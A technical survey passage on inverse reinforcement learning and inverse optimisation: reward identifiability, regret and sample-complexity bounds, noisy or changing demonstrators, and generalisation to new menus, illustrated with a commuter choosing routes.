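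In the bridge example of potential shaping, a later penalty cancels the bonus of 4.5 for arriving. Suppose the city changes the turn that led on to the bridge so that it leads to a ferry terminal, where Φ is 0. A learner that has stored one reward for each junction and turn still credits the turn with 4.5, but the driver never reaches the bridge or incurs the penalty. The learner will therefore recommend the ferry even if it is worse than the alternative by 4.4.

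If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, as DARKO assumes, the demonstrator occasionally takes every action, so untaken actions are no longer a problem. Shaping is then the only ambiguity within a fixed environment. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, except for unreachable states.

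### Removing the shaping term

Economists usually get rid of the shaping term by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, say at zero. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was known. Kang shows how the rest follows from the demonstrator's choice probabilities π. Let a₀ be the anchor and V(s) the soft value of state s. Then

V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s).

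This equation has exactly one solution, and every other reward follows from it:

r(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

Consider a single decision in which a commuter can also stay at home, for a reward of 0. The commuter takes the fast route on 36.1 per cent of mornings, takes the pleasant one on 44.1 per cent, and stays at home on 19.8 per cent. The natural logarithm of 36.1/19.8 is 0.6 and that of 44.1/19.8 is 0.8, which are the true weights.

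Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for a single environment, where a suitable shaping term can set the anchor's reward to zero in every state. But for the same reason, no amount of data from that environment can reveal a wrong anchor, and the error may appear in a new environment.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant instead to learn which part of the reward is shaping. According to Kang's analysis, even if training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic, AIRL recovers only log π(a | s), which the demonstrator's choice frequencies already reveal. Extracting the reward from this also requires that the reward depend on the state alone and that the states be connected in a suitable way. If any of these conditions fails, the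 reward remains ambiguous.

### When low regret does bring the estimate close

Regret says something about the weights if every wrong set of weights has a noticeably higher prediction loss. Let L(w) be the expected loss of w on a fresh menu, and suppose that the true weights w* minimise it. Say that L has curvature μ > 0 if, for every candidate w,

L(w) ≥ L(w*) + (μ/2)|w − w*|².

When menus and choices come independently from one distribution, online-to-batch conversion limits the expected excess loss of the averaged weights, L(w̄) − L(w*), to the expected average regret. Hence

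expected |w̄ − w*|² ≤ (2/μ) × expected regret / T.

If the regret is at most c√T, the right-hand side is at most 2c/(μ√T). The bound on the distance itself then shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

For example, suppose that a fair coin decides which of the two routes is open each morning, and the commuter either takes it or stays at home for a reward of 0. The commuter chooses by DARKO's rule, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the choice. If p is the probability of going, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the open route's weight is p(1 − p). This is at least 0.197 for weights between −1 and 1, and each route is open half the time, so μ is about 0.098. Gradient descent within the unit ball has regret of at most √T, so the expected squared error is at most 20.3/√T. This bound corresponds to a distance of 0.45 after 10,000 mornings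 and 0.14 after a million.

When both routes are open every day, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two weights. The loss is therefore flat in the direction (1, 1), so μ = 0 and the bound is vacuous, however small the regret.

When the demonstrator never errs, the usual prediction loss compares the demonstrator's choice with the item that the candidate weights w rank highest. This loss is zero at every positive multiple of the true weights w* and also at w = 0, so it has no curvature, whatever the menus. Low regret can still reveal the direction of w* if the menus vary enough.

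Suppose there are two features, w* has length 1, and each menu holds two items whose difference has length 1 and a uniformly random direction. If the estimate points at an angle θ from w*, the two disagree on a fraction θ/π of the menus, and averaging over those menus gives an expected shortfall of (1 − cos θ)/π. Rescale the estimate to length 1 and call it ŵ. Then |ŵ − w*|² = 2(1 − cos θ), so

expected shortfall = |ŵ − w*|²/(2π).

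Here regret and squared error are equal up to a constant factor. For two features, the cap of 12.75√d on the total shortfall is about 18, so the squared errors of the learner's estimates over all rounds add up to at most 2π × 18, or 113, in expectation. Over 10,000 rounds they average at most 0.011, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.11. Low regret implies accurate estimates here because the menus keep testing every direction. The caps also hold for menus that test only one direction, but then low regret doesn't show that the learner has learned the rest of the reward.

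### Faster rates from the whole log

The rate T^(−1/4) comes more from deriving it through regret than from any difficulty in the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour fit the weights to a full record of n independent journeys and prove that the squared error shrinks at the rate 1/n.

They use the loss V(s₀) − w·F_obs, the one that stays convex when transitions are random. A simplified version of their argument shows where the improvement comes from. Let Δ be the average features in the log minus the demonstrator's true average. The data enter the loss only through w·F_obs, so the loss on the log is L(w) − w·Δ. If ŵ minimises it, then

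L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ (ŵ − w*)·Δ ≤ |ŵ − w*| × |Δ|.

Curvature makes the left-hand side at least (μ/2)|ŵ − w*|². Dividing by |ŵ − w*| leaves

|ŵ − w*| ≤ (2/μ)|Δ|.

Since Δ is the average of n independent errors, its length is of order 1/√n. The excess loss is at most a product of two small quantities, whereas the regret argument bounds it by a single term of order 1/√T. In the example with one open route each morning, the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives an expected squared error of about 18/n. After 10,000 mornings, this corresponds to a distance of about 0.04, compared with the 0.45 guaranteed by the regret bound.

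The error measure in the full theorem gives less weight to directions in which the loss is flat. The theorem requires a minimum number of journeys, which grows as the curvature shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors, at least when transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator follows the model.

Their formula for the curvature matrix uses the features that each action leads to, on average, minus the average over the actions the demonstrator might have taken in that state. The matrix is the expected sum of the outer products of these differences along a journey, divided by the strength of the demonstrator's randomness. A combination of weights is therefore learnable only if the demonstrator's actions affect the corresponding combination of features.

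The flat directions are also the same for all weights, so a learner that knows the environment can compute them from any guess at the weights and find out in advance what it will never learn. On the commuter's old menu, it would find that (1, 1) is flat before the commuter made any trips.

When transitions are random, the convex loss may need more data than the non-convex likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both computationally practical and as accurate as the data allow, even for small environments. If no weights in the class explain the demonstrator, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights, which may have little to do with what the demonstrator wants.

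### Learners that choose their own tasks

A learner that can design the tasks can choose informative ones instead of relying on the menus it is given. Amin and colleagues give such a learner an artificial environment with a reference state, which has zero reward and which no action leaves. In every other state, one action keeps the person there forever and the other leads to the reference state. The person shows which action they would take in each state. If they would stay, the state's hidden reward plus its task reward is at least zero. If they would leave, the sum is at most zero.

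The learner can therefore find each hidden reward by binary search. Suppose one hidden reward is −0.9. With a task reward of 0, the person leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0. The learner raises the task reward to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the person leaves every time. After these four tasks, the learner knows that the hidden reward is between −1 and −0.875.

Each demonstration halves the range for every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to bring every estimate within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. But when nature chooses the tasks, it can force any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the binary search, because each of its demonstrations has to cover every state. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a similar search works without task rewards, by changing only the environment.

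Amin and colleagues also show that, when nature chooses the tasks, every weight in the learner's estimate is within ε of the true one if no task could ever again cause a mistake larger than ε, however the learner breaks ties. If the estimate c were off by more than ε in weight j, nature could set the task reward to −c and offer a choice between nothing and one unit of feature j. The learner would value both options at zero and might pick either. Their true values would differ by more than ε, so one of the picks would be a mistake larger than ε.

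Regret counts only the mistakes the learner has made, so it can vanish even if the condition, which covers every mistake the learner could make, does not hold. With weights (0, 1), for example, the commuter's learner makes no mistakes on the old menu but makes one when roadworks change the menu. The learner cannot confirm that no possible mistakes remain just by waiting for the tasks that nature supplies.

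In between is a learner that can set the task reward but has to work with a fixed menu of K items. How much it can learn depends on what Amin and colleagues call the spread of the menu. Subtract the average item from every item and put the results side by side in a matrix. The spread is its d-th largest singular value, which measures how much the menu varies in the direction where it varies least. After a number of tasks of order d² log(d/ε), each weight can be within

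ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the true one.

On the commuter's old menu, the subtraction leaves (½, −½) and (−½, ½). These vary in only one direction, so the spread is zero, and no task reward can reveal the sum of the two weights. Adding the option of staying at home, (0, 0), raises the spread to 0.58 and brings each weight within 1.73ε. With a large menu, the factor √((K − 1)/2) could be very large, but the theorem also holds for any subset of the items, so the learner can pick a small, varied subset.

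The proof sets the task reward to −c, which makes every item look equally good to the learner. Its count of tasks then assumes that the learner happens to propose the worst item. A real learner does not know which item is worst, but it could propose them one after another until the person objects, which multiplies the number of tasks by at most K. If the person objects to none of them, the estimate is already accurate enough.

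### Estimating every compatible reward

Instead of looking for a single reward, Metelli and colleagues estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. This would help the commuter's learner detect that it can't be sure which route is better on the new menu. Among non-negative weights of length 1 that fit the old menu, some favour the fast route on the new menu and others the pleasant one. Recommending the pleasant route could fall short by up to 0.35, and recommending the fast one by up to 0.5. A cautious learner would still pick the pleasant route, because its worst case is smaller, and lose 0.2, but it would have good reason to ask the commuter first.

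For a task of H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1 that may differ from step to step, the set consists of all rewards of the form

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] − Aₕ(s, a).

V is an arbitrary function that is zero after the last step and acts as a shaping potential. A is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. The formula depends only on whether the demonstrator ever takes an action, not how often, because an optimal demonstrator takes only optimal actions.

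The learner has to estimate the transitions and the demonstrator's policy from samples, so it ends up with a slightly different set. Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the nearest reward in the other. They let the learner sample the result of any action, and the demonstrator's action, in any state it likes. To bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, any such learner needs a number of samples of order at least

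(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For 20 junctions, two turns at each, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 92 million samples, ignoring constants.

Restrictions on the reward that seem sensible can make the set impossible to estimate reliably. Suppose a driver always takes the left road at a fork. The left road leads to the coast 51 per cent of the time and to the city otherwise, while the right road leads to each half the time. If rewards depend only on where the driver ends up, the coast must be worth at least as much as the city. A learner that estimates the 51 per cent as 49 will infer the opposite. If the coast is worth 1 and the city −1, the nearest reward in the learner's set values both at 0, so a tiny error in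 the transition probabilities produces an error of 1 in the reward. Rewards that also depend on the action avoid this jump, because a small change to the reward for turning left compensates for the error in the probabilities.

A learner usually can't sample any state it likes and has to navigate there first. The AceIRL algorithm, presented by Lindner and colleagues in 2022, handles this case. It tracks which rewards are still plausible and plans paths to the parts of the environment that would narrow them down most. In the worst case, its sample bound matches that of a learner that can sample any state directly.

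Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's faster rates give a squared error of order 1/n after n journeys, so an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² journeys, the same dependence as for feasible sets. The rates are fast compared with older bounds of order 1/√n on the excess loss, which would require on the order of 1/ε⁴ journeys. They also depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, but this requires a linear reward and a loss with curvature.

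A compromise is to pick one member of the set by a fixed rule. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) chooses the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the situations the demonstrator meets. The method first estimates the demonstrator's choice probabilities from one long run of behaviour, whose steps need not be independent. It then removes as much of the log-probabilities as a shaping term can account for. This step is a projection, so it does not magnify errors from the first.

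If a model with a fixed number of parameters describes the choice probabilities, the squared error after N steps is of order 1/N, up to logarithms. If we know only that the probabilities vary smoothly with a state described by m numbers, the squared error is of order N^(−2b/(m + 2b)), where b measures the smoothness. With b = 2 and m = 16, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for rewards whose shaping term is known.

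More data brings this estimate closer to the chosen member of the set, which may not be the true reward. When the commuter picks between the two routes by DARKO's rule, the chosen reward is −0.11 for the fast route and 0.09 for the pleasant one. The difference of 0.2 is right, but the true values are 0.6 and 0.8. If the pleasant route closes and the only alternative is to stay at home for a reward of 0, a learner using this reward will keep the commuter at home, at a loss of 0.6.

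## Demonstrators who err, improve or change their minds

A single careless choice can permanently mislead some of the learners described so far. Suppose the commuter, whose true weights are (0.6, 0.8), absent-mindedly takes the fast route one morning. A learner that keeps only the weights consistent with every choice then discards all weights that favour comfort, including the true ones. The vote over many accuracies similarly deletes the finer tests based on accurate candidates and never restores them.

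The proofs of the bounds on total shortfall also fail, because they require (wₜ − w*)·gₜ, where gₜ is the recommendation minus the choice, to be at least zero in every round. A mistaken choice can make it negative.

### Two regrets and the gap between them

When the demonstrator errs, a learner can match their choices without choosing the best actions. The learner's regret against the best actions exceeds its regret against the demonstrator's choices by exactly D, the total reward the demonstrator loses through these errors.

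Suppose the commuter takes the fast route by mistake one morning in ten, losing 0.2 in reward each time. Over 10,000 mornings, D is 200. A learner that recommends the fast route equally often has, on average, no regret against the commuter. Its regret against the best route is 200 and grows in proportion to T. A learner that always recommends the pleasant route has no regret against the best route and −200 against the commuter.

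Gradient descent's 2√T bound on regret against the demonstrator's choices holds however badly the demonstrator chooses, because the proof relies only on the learner recommending the best item under its own estimate. Over those 10,000 mornings, the learner's regret is at most 200 against the commuter's choices and 400 against the best route.

### Bounds that depend on the size of the errors

A bound of order √T is disappointing if the demonstrator hardly ever errs. For a finite list of N candidate rewards, Joshi and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing update of their voting rule with a softer one. They multiply each candidate's weight by 1 + γ raised to the learner's shortfall under that candidate, and by 1 − γ raised to the demonstrator's. A mistake therefore reduces the true reward's weight but never sets it to zero. The learner's total shortfall is at most

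(1 + 2γ)D + (log₂ N)/γ.

Subtracting D leaves a regret against the choices of at most 2γD + (log₂ N)/γ. A small γ makes the demonstrator's errors less harmful but slows learning. The best γ gives a bound of 2√(2D log₂ N), which is never more than order √(T log N). With 100 candidates and D = 200, the bound is about 103. To choose this γ, however, the learner needs a good estimate of D in advance.

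The same trade-off affects how many demonstrations a learner needs when questions come independently from one distribution. If the demonstrator never errs, reducing the learner's average shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about ten times as many demonstrations. If the demonstrator has a fixed average shortfall of its own, reducing the learner's gap to the demonstrator from 0.1 to 0.01 can take about 100 times as many.

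*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* handles linear rewards without knowing D. The prediction loss of the true weights equals the demonstrator's shortfall, so it adds up to D. With the true weights as the comparator, a regret bound that depends on the comparator's loss instead of T is therefore a bound in terms of D.

The method modifies the learner that revokes its updates. A parameter ε between 0 and 1 controls how cautious it is. With a small ε, the learner starts with a larger matrix and takes shorter steps, so a wrong choice does less damage. Its regret against the choices is of order √d/ε + εD. Since the best ε depends on D, Sakaue runs several learners with ε = 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, adding one each time the number of rounds doubles, and mixes their estimates. A standard mixture would add a term that grows, very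 slowly, with T. Sakaue combines the learners two at a time in a way that avoids this, and the regret is of order

√d + d^(1/4) √D.

This is again of order √d when the demonstrator never errs. When the demonstrator errs at a constant rate, D grows in proportion to T, and gradient descent has the better guarantee because its bound contains no factor of d.

Dewasurendra bounds regret against the best actions instead. The robust version of the vote also softens its updates, and it makes each test more tolerant, so that a choice with a shortfall of at most 2⁻ʲ/3 always passes the witness at accuracy j. A larger error costs that witness a factor of 1 − γ. An error of size z can affect only the accuracies with 2⁻ʲ < 3z, and the sum of 2⁻ʲ over those is less than 6z. This is why the bound contains a multiple of D. With γ = 1/4 and shortfalls scaled to between 0 and 1, the total for linear rewards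 is at most about

7.7D + 16d + 6.

Spacing the accuracies more finely reduces the multiple to 1 + η for any η up to 1, but the term in d then grows like (1/η) log(1/η).

### Choices worse than the recommendation

Cai and colleagues measure error differently, by a quantity C that is roughly the total amount by which the demonstrator's choices are worse than the learner's recommendations. A demonstrator who often misses the best item but always does at least as well as the learner has C = 0. Their learner's regret against the choices is of order d + C, but the learner needs an upper bound on C beforehand. Its steps shrink so quickly that they can cover only a limited distance in total. An adversary could use false choices to lead the estimate so far away that it can no longer return. The learner would then lose a fixed amount in every round, even if the adversary chose honestly from then on.

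Revoking old updates lets the learner take long steps again. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* gives a bound of order √d + C for an unknown C, but only outlines the proof. An ordinary round with loss rₜ reduces the squared distance to the true weights by at least αrₜ, apart from terms with a fixed total. A round in which rₜ is negative may increase that distance by up to 3α|rₜ|, and these increases add a multiple of C to the bound.

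Oki and Sakaue count wrong choices regardless of their size. Their learner for M-convex menus records comparisons, such as "apples are worth more than pears". If a shopper who prefers pears to plums picks plums by mistake, the learner records the wrong comparison without detecting the mistake. When the shopper later picks pears over plums, the two records contradict each other, so the learner erases all its records and starts again.

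Each restart requires at least one wrong choice since the previous restart. With K wrong choices, the regret is therefore of order (K + 1) d log d, and the learner does not need to know K. The argument assumes that no two fruits are worth the same, since otherwise a contradiction might only reflect a tie. With ten fruits, the learner can disagree with the shopper at most 32 times before the records become contradictory, and once more when they do. The total is at most 33K + 32 disagreements, which is no guarantee if one choice in 33 is wrong. The count also treats a slip that loses almost no value the same as a disastrous one.

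| Learner | Order of the bound | Regret against | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | Choices | Nothing about errors |
| Joshi and colleagues, N candidates | √(D log N) + log N | Choices | An estimate of D |
| Sakaue, mixture of cautious learners | √d + d^(1/4) √D | Choices | Nothing about errors |
| Dewasurendra, soft vote | D + d | Best actions | Nothing about errors |
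| Cai and colleagues | d + C | Choices | An upper bound on C |
| *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* | √d + C | Choices | Nothing about errors |
| Oki and Sakaue, M-convex menus | (K + 1) d log d | Choices | Nothing about errors |

### A test on film ratings

Dewasurendra tested the soft vote on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. A standard model first represented each film by two numbers and a general popularity score, and each user by a vector of two weights. For each of the ten users with the most ratings, the learner had to find only the direction of this vector, which is a single angle.

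Each user then faced 256 menus of ten films they had rated. The fitted model served as the true reward. The demonstrated choice was the film the user had actually rated highest, which was often not the best film according to the model.

| Total shortfall over 256 menus | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Soft vote | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Proper learner trained on pairwise comparisons | 7.74 | 5.49 |
| The demonstrated choices | 14.82 | 13.78 |

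The vote did better than the demonstrated choices for all ten users and better than the proper learner for seven. The theorem guarantees much less than this, since 7.7 × 14.82 alone is about 114. The experiment used 4,810 tests per user and took 1.62 seconds of processor time in total.

This shows that a learner can do better than the choices it learns from, but the conditions were favourable. The "errors" are differences between a person's ratings and a two-factor summary of those same ratings, so some may come from flaws in the model. Others probably come from ties, because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and the test used identification numbers to choose among films that shared the top rating. These errors have little to do with the user's taste, so they tend to cancel out. Dewasurendra calls the test "deliberately modest" and did not check whether the model predicts new ratings.

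### Feedback that only improves on the recommendation

People often correct a recommendation without looking for the best alternative. Someone who gets poor search results may click the fourth because it is better than the first, and never see the ideal page. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) called learning from such corrections coactive learning.

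Suppose that each correction xₜ closes at least a fraction a of the gap between the recommendation yₜ and the best item, apart from an error ξₜ:

w*·(xₜ − yₜ) ≥ a × shortfallₜ − ξₜ.

The learner is the ordinary perceptron, which adds xₜ − yₜ to its weights after each correction. The earlier proof that its regret is at most 2√T, with w* and the items in the unit ball, never required xₜ to be the best item under the true weights. It therefore also limits the sum of all the improvements w*·(xₜ − yₜ) to 2√T, so

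total shortfall ≤ (2√T + Σ ξₜ)/a.

This bounds regret relative to the best actions, although the person may never have demonstrated one. If every correction closes a tenth of the gap to the best action and there are no errors, total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 2,000.

Cai and colleagues note that their analysis requires only that the demonstrator's choice be at least as good as the recommendation. The same is true of the October 2026 learner, so the demonstrator's choices improve on its recommendations by at most 12.75√d in total. If the coactive condition also holds without errors, the total shortfall against the best actions is at most 12.75√d/a. For ten features and a = 0.1, this bound is about 403, however long the learner runs.

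The fraction a is essential. Suppose the commuter knows a much better third route but accepts the recommendation without bothering to mention it. Because the commuter's choice matches the recommendation, the learner has no regret against the commuter and learns nothing, even though it recommends a much worse route than the third one every morning.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A newcomer to the city has to try both routes to find out which is better. Their early mistakes add to D, but D grows more slowly as they learn. The √D bound then works well for the learner, because the learner's extra regret eventually becomes small compared with the newcomer's shortfall.

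An observer can also learn things from the newcomer's exploration that an expert's choices don't reveal. An infallible commuter who always takes the pleasant route reveals that it is better, but not by how much. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer who sees no payoffs can estimate such differences from the choices of a demonstrator who follows a good bandit algorithm.

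One such algorithm is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It takes the route with the highest average payoff so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of mornings so far and n is how often it has tried that route. Each trip reduces the bonus of the chosen route, so the two totals stay close to each other. After T mornings,

difference in average payoff ≈ √(2 ln T) × (1/√n_fast − 1/√n_pleasant).

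The newcomer takes the fast route on about 310 of the first 10,000 mornings if the true difference is 0.2, and on about 94 if it is 0.4. An observer who knows the algorithm can therefore infer the difference from the count.

An observer learns less from a better demonstrator. Averages over n trips have random errors of order 1/√n, while the difference is of order √(ln T / n), so the relative error of the estimate shrinks only like 1/√(ln T). Halving that error would require increasing the number of mornings from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound that expresses this trade-off for any demonstrator. The calculation also requires knowing how the demonstrator explores, which is a strong assumption about a person.

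An observer can also learn about a demonstrator's rewards by offering payments. A settled commuter switches to the fast route once the payment for it exceeds 0.2, so a few well-chosen offers reveal the difference in reward between the routes. A newcomer, however, might switch only because of an unlucky traffic jam. *Estimating and Incentivizing Imperfect-Knowledge Agents with Hidden Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a payer who faces an agent like the newcomer and never sees its rewards. It gives an estimator that uses only past payments and choices, proves that the estimator approaches the agent's true rewards, and bounds the payer's regret.

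Less is known for general menus. Oki and Sakaue list demonstrators who themselves run a learning algorithm as one of the cases that would need further ideas.

### Preferences that change

The commuter may also start to value speed more, perhaps after having a child. Against a fixed comparator, either the old choices or the new ones then look like mistakes. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner in each round with the weights the demonstrator has at that time, w*ₜ. The bound depends on the total change

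P = Σ |w*ₜ₊₁ − w*ₜ|.

Zinkevich used this approach in 2003, in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, and it takes only one extra step in the proof for gradient descent. That proof follows the squared distance between the estimate and the true weights. When the true weights move by a distance p inside the unit ball, the squared distance rises by at most 4p, since no two points in the ball are more than 2 apart. The regret against the demonstrator's choices is therefore at most

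(1 + 4P)/(2α) + 2αT,

and the best step size α makes this 2√((1 + 4P)T). With P = 0 it is the familiar 2√T.

If the commuter's weights drift from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) over 10,000 mornings, P is about 0.28 and the bound rises from 200 to 292. If they jump back and forth between the two every 100 mornings, P is 28 and the bound is 2,126, which is more than the learner would lose by recommending the wrong one of the two original routes every morning. The best step size depends on P, which is unknown in advance, but the learner can again run several learners with different step sizes and mix them.

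Restarting works better for rare, sudden changes. If the shopper makes no mistakes and never values two fruits equally, their choices from M-convex menus never contradict each other between two changes of taste, so each change causes at most one restart. With ten fruits and S changes, Oki and Sakaue's learner therefore disagrees with the shopper at most 33S + 32 times. Counting every choice after a change as an error would give a far worse bound.

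When the commuter takes an unusual route, the learner can't at first distinguish a mistake from a new preference. A larger step size lets it adapt faster to new preferences, but also makes mistakes change its reward estimate more.

### Random mistakes and systematic bias

Random mistakes, even at a constant rate, need not cause lasting regret against the truth. Sakaue proves this for contextual search, where the learner predicts a number and is told only whether it was too high or too low. For example, an app might guess what a ride is worth to a passenger, who answers "more" or "less". Each answer must be correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, whatever happened before.

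The learner uses the same mixture as before. In each round, its expected loss exceeds that of the true weights by at least κ times its prediction error. If E is the expected total error, the regret bound then gives, up to constants,

κE ≤ √d + d^(1/4) √E,

so E is at most of order √d/κ², however many rounds there are. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, κ is 0.5 and 1/κ² is 4. If 45 per cent are wrong, 1/κ² is 100. No learner can improve on the order of this bound, whereas the earlier one grew like d²⁵.

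The condition on κ has to hold for every question, including those where the options are nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry model violates it, because it gives each of two nearly equal options a probability close to 1/2. The bounds in terms of D cover this case better, since a wrong choice between such options adds almost nothing to D.

Systematic bias violates the condition more seriously. Suppose the commuter's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), but they always overrate speed and take the fast route every morning, with a shortfall of 0.2 each time. An infallible commuter with weights of (0.8, 0.6) would make the same choices. Any learner with a cap on its total shortfall for infallible demonstrators must therefore recommend the fast route on all but a limited number of mornings. Its total shortfall under the biased commuter's true weights is then at least D minus a constant. So the multiple of D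 in Dewasurendra's bound can't fall below one for such a learner, and the 1 + η in the finer version is nearly the best possible.

The bounds that measure regret against the demonstrator's choices hold under any bias. They guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the biased commuter. That may be enough for an apprentice, but it is a poor result for someone who wanted help with a bad habit.

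Some biases can be detected from the choices. If the commuter tends to take whichever route the app lists first, no weights on speed and comfort will explain all the choices, as with the commuter who decided by the weather. But if an engineer responds by adding list position as a feature, the learner will treat the habit as a preference and recommend the first route because it comes first.

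## Whether a bound on past decisions carries over to new ones

Suppose a learner has advised the commuter for 10,000 mornings with very little regret, which means its advice on those mornings was good. The commuter may hope the advice will also be good tomorrow, when the set of available routes will be new but of the usual kind. Or the commuter may move to another city and hand the learned reward to a self-driving car, which will search for the routes that score highest under it.

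Tomorrow's advice and the car's driving both rely on assumptions that a regret bound for past mornings does not include. The advice relies on tomorrow's menu coming from the same source as the old ones, and the driving relies on the learned reward being right about roads that the commuter rarely or never took.

### Fresh menus of the usual kind

Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, assume that menus are independent draws from one distribution and that the demonstrator always picks the unique best item. The learner chooses weights that explain all T demonstrations. Many weights usually do, so it takes those that minimize some convex function, such as the length of the weight vector. With probability 1 − β, the share of fresh menus on which these weights contradict the demonstrator is at most

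2(d + ln(1/β))/T.

For ten features, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, that is 2.6 per cent.

The bound on the failure rate averaged over possible data sets has a shorter proof. Suppose we draw T + 1 menus, set one aside at random, and fit the weights to the rest. If the weights fail to explain the menu set aside, adding it to the data would change them, because the fitted weights must explain every menu in the data. In d dimensions, the minimum of a convex function under convex constraints depends on at most d of the constraints, so at most d of the T + 1 menus would change the weights when added to the others. The chance that the menu set aside is one of these, and therefore the average failure rate, is at most d/(T + 1), or 1 per cent for ten features and 999 demonstrations.

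Ties can make this guarantee hollow. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) value the commuter's two usual routes equally, so they never contradict a choice. A learner that broke the tie in favour of the fast route would still be wrong every morning. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this by requiring the chosen item x to beat each alternative y by at least the distance between them:

w·(x − y) ≥ |x − y|.

The shortest w that satisfies all these conditions is the incentre. It points along the axis of the widest round cone that fits inside the set of consistent weights, whereas the circumcentre is the axis of the narrowest cone around that set. With the incentre, the bound limits how often the learner's actual recommendation is wrong. (The consistent set must have some thickness, which is automatic for finite menus with a unique best item.)

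On the commuter's old menu, the incentre is (−0.71, 0.71). It correctly selects the pleasant route every morning, although it gives speed a negative weight. It still selects that route after roadworks halve its comfort, which is a mistake. The theorem allows this mistake because the old distribution did not include the roadworks menu.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on simulated menus of 15 items with 5, 10 or 20 features. After up to 300 demonstrations, they counted wrong recommendations on 1,000 new menus. The error rate fell roughly like 1/T and was higher with more features, as the theory predicts, and the incentre did best throughout. They also tried a method that needs less computation and repeatedly corrects the worst violation in the log. After as many corrections as demonstrations, it did about as well as exact fitting without a margin. The theorem doesn't cover this method,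 because its weights may be inconsistent with some of the data. The simulated demonstrator never erred, and Fatemi and colleagues leave noisy choices to future work.

The error rate also limits regret. If weights and items lie in the unit ball, a wrong recommendation loses at most 2, so the expected regret in round t is at most 2d/t. Over T rounds, the total is at most about 2d(1 + ln(T/d)), which is about 158 for ten features and 10,000 rounds.

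### Menus aimed at the learner's estimate

Fitting a reward function to the log of past decisions and recommending the item with the highest fitted reward can fail badly when an adversary picks the menus. Besbes and colleagues show this for the circumcentre, even though it gives the best worst-case guarantee for a single new menu.

Suppose there are three features, and the weights consistent with the decisions so far form half of a round cap, cut along its diameter. The full cap's rim is 45 degrees from its centre. The narrowest cone around the half cap has the same axis as the narrowest cone around the full cap, so the circumcentre lies in the middle of the straight edge. The adversary now offers two items one unit apart, with their difference almost perpendicular to the circumcentre but tilted just enough that the learner slightly prefers the wrong item.

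If the true weights lie on the rim, as far as possible from the straight edge, the learner loses about 0.71. The demonstrator's choice rules out only a sliver along the straight edge. The remaining region is again almost half a cap, with its circumcentre on the new edge, so the adversary can do the same in the next round. If the slivers are thin enough, the learner loses nearly 0.71 in each of T rounds.

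Independently drawn menus do not change in response to the estimate. After many demonstrations, menus that would expose an error in it must be rare, because a common one would probably have appeared already.

Still, independence doesn't help every estimator much. Some estimators pick the consistent weights that maximize a fixed linear function. Fatemi and colleagues construct a problem with independent menus on which every such estimator has expected regret of at least d ln((T + 1)/(d + 1)). The chosen weights always lie at a corner of the consistent set, where d constraints meet, and a new constraint cuts off that corner with probability about d/T. At the time, the best efficient bounds for adversarial menus were also of order d log T, so Fatemi and colleagues concluded that independent menus were effectively no easier for this class of estimators.

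The bounds published later in 2026 show that the logarithm comes from the estimators. They limit the total shortfall to 12.75√d for every sequence of menus, including independent ones. By online-to-batch conversion, an estimate picked at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall of at most 12.75√d/T on a new menu. With more than 40 features, this is lower than the incentre's bound of 2d/(T + 1), but it doesn't limit how often the recommendation is wrong.

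### Optimizing a learned reward

All of these guarantees for new menus hold on average over the distribution that produced the data. A system that optimizes the learned reward moves away from that distribution because it selects for high scores.

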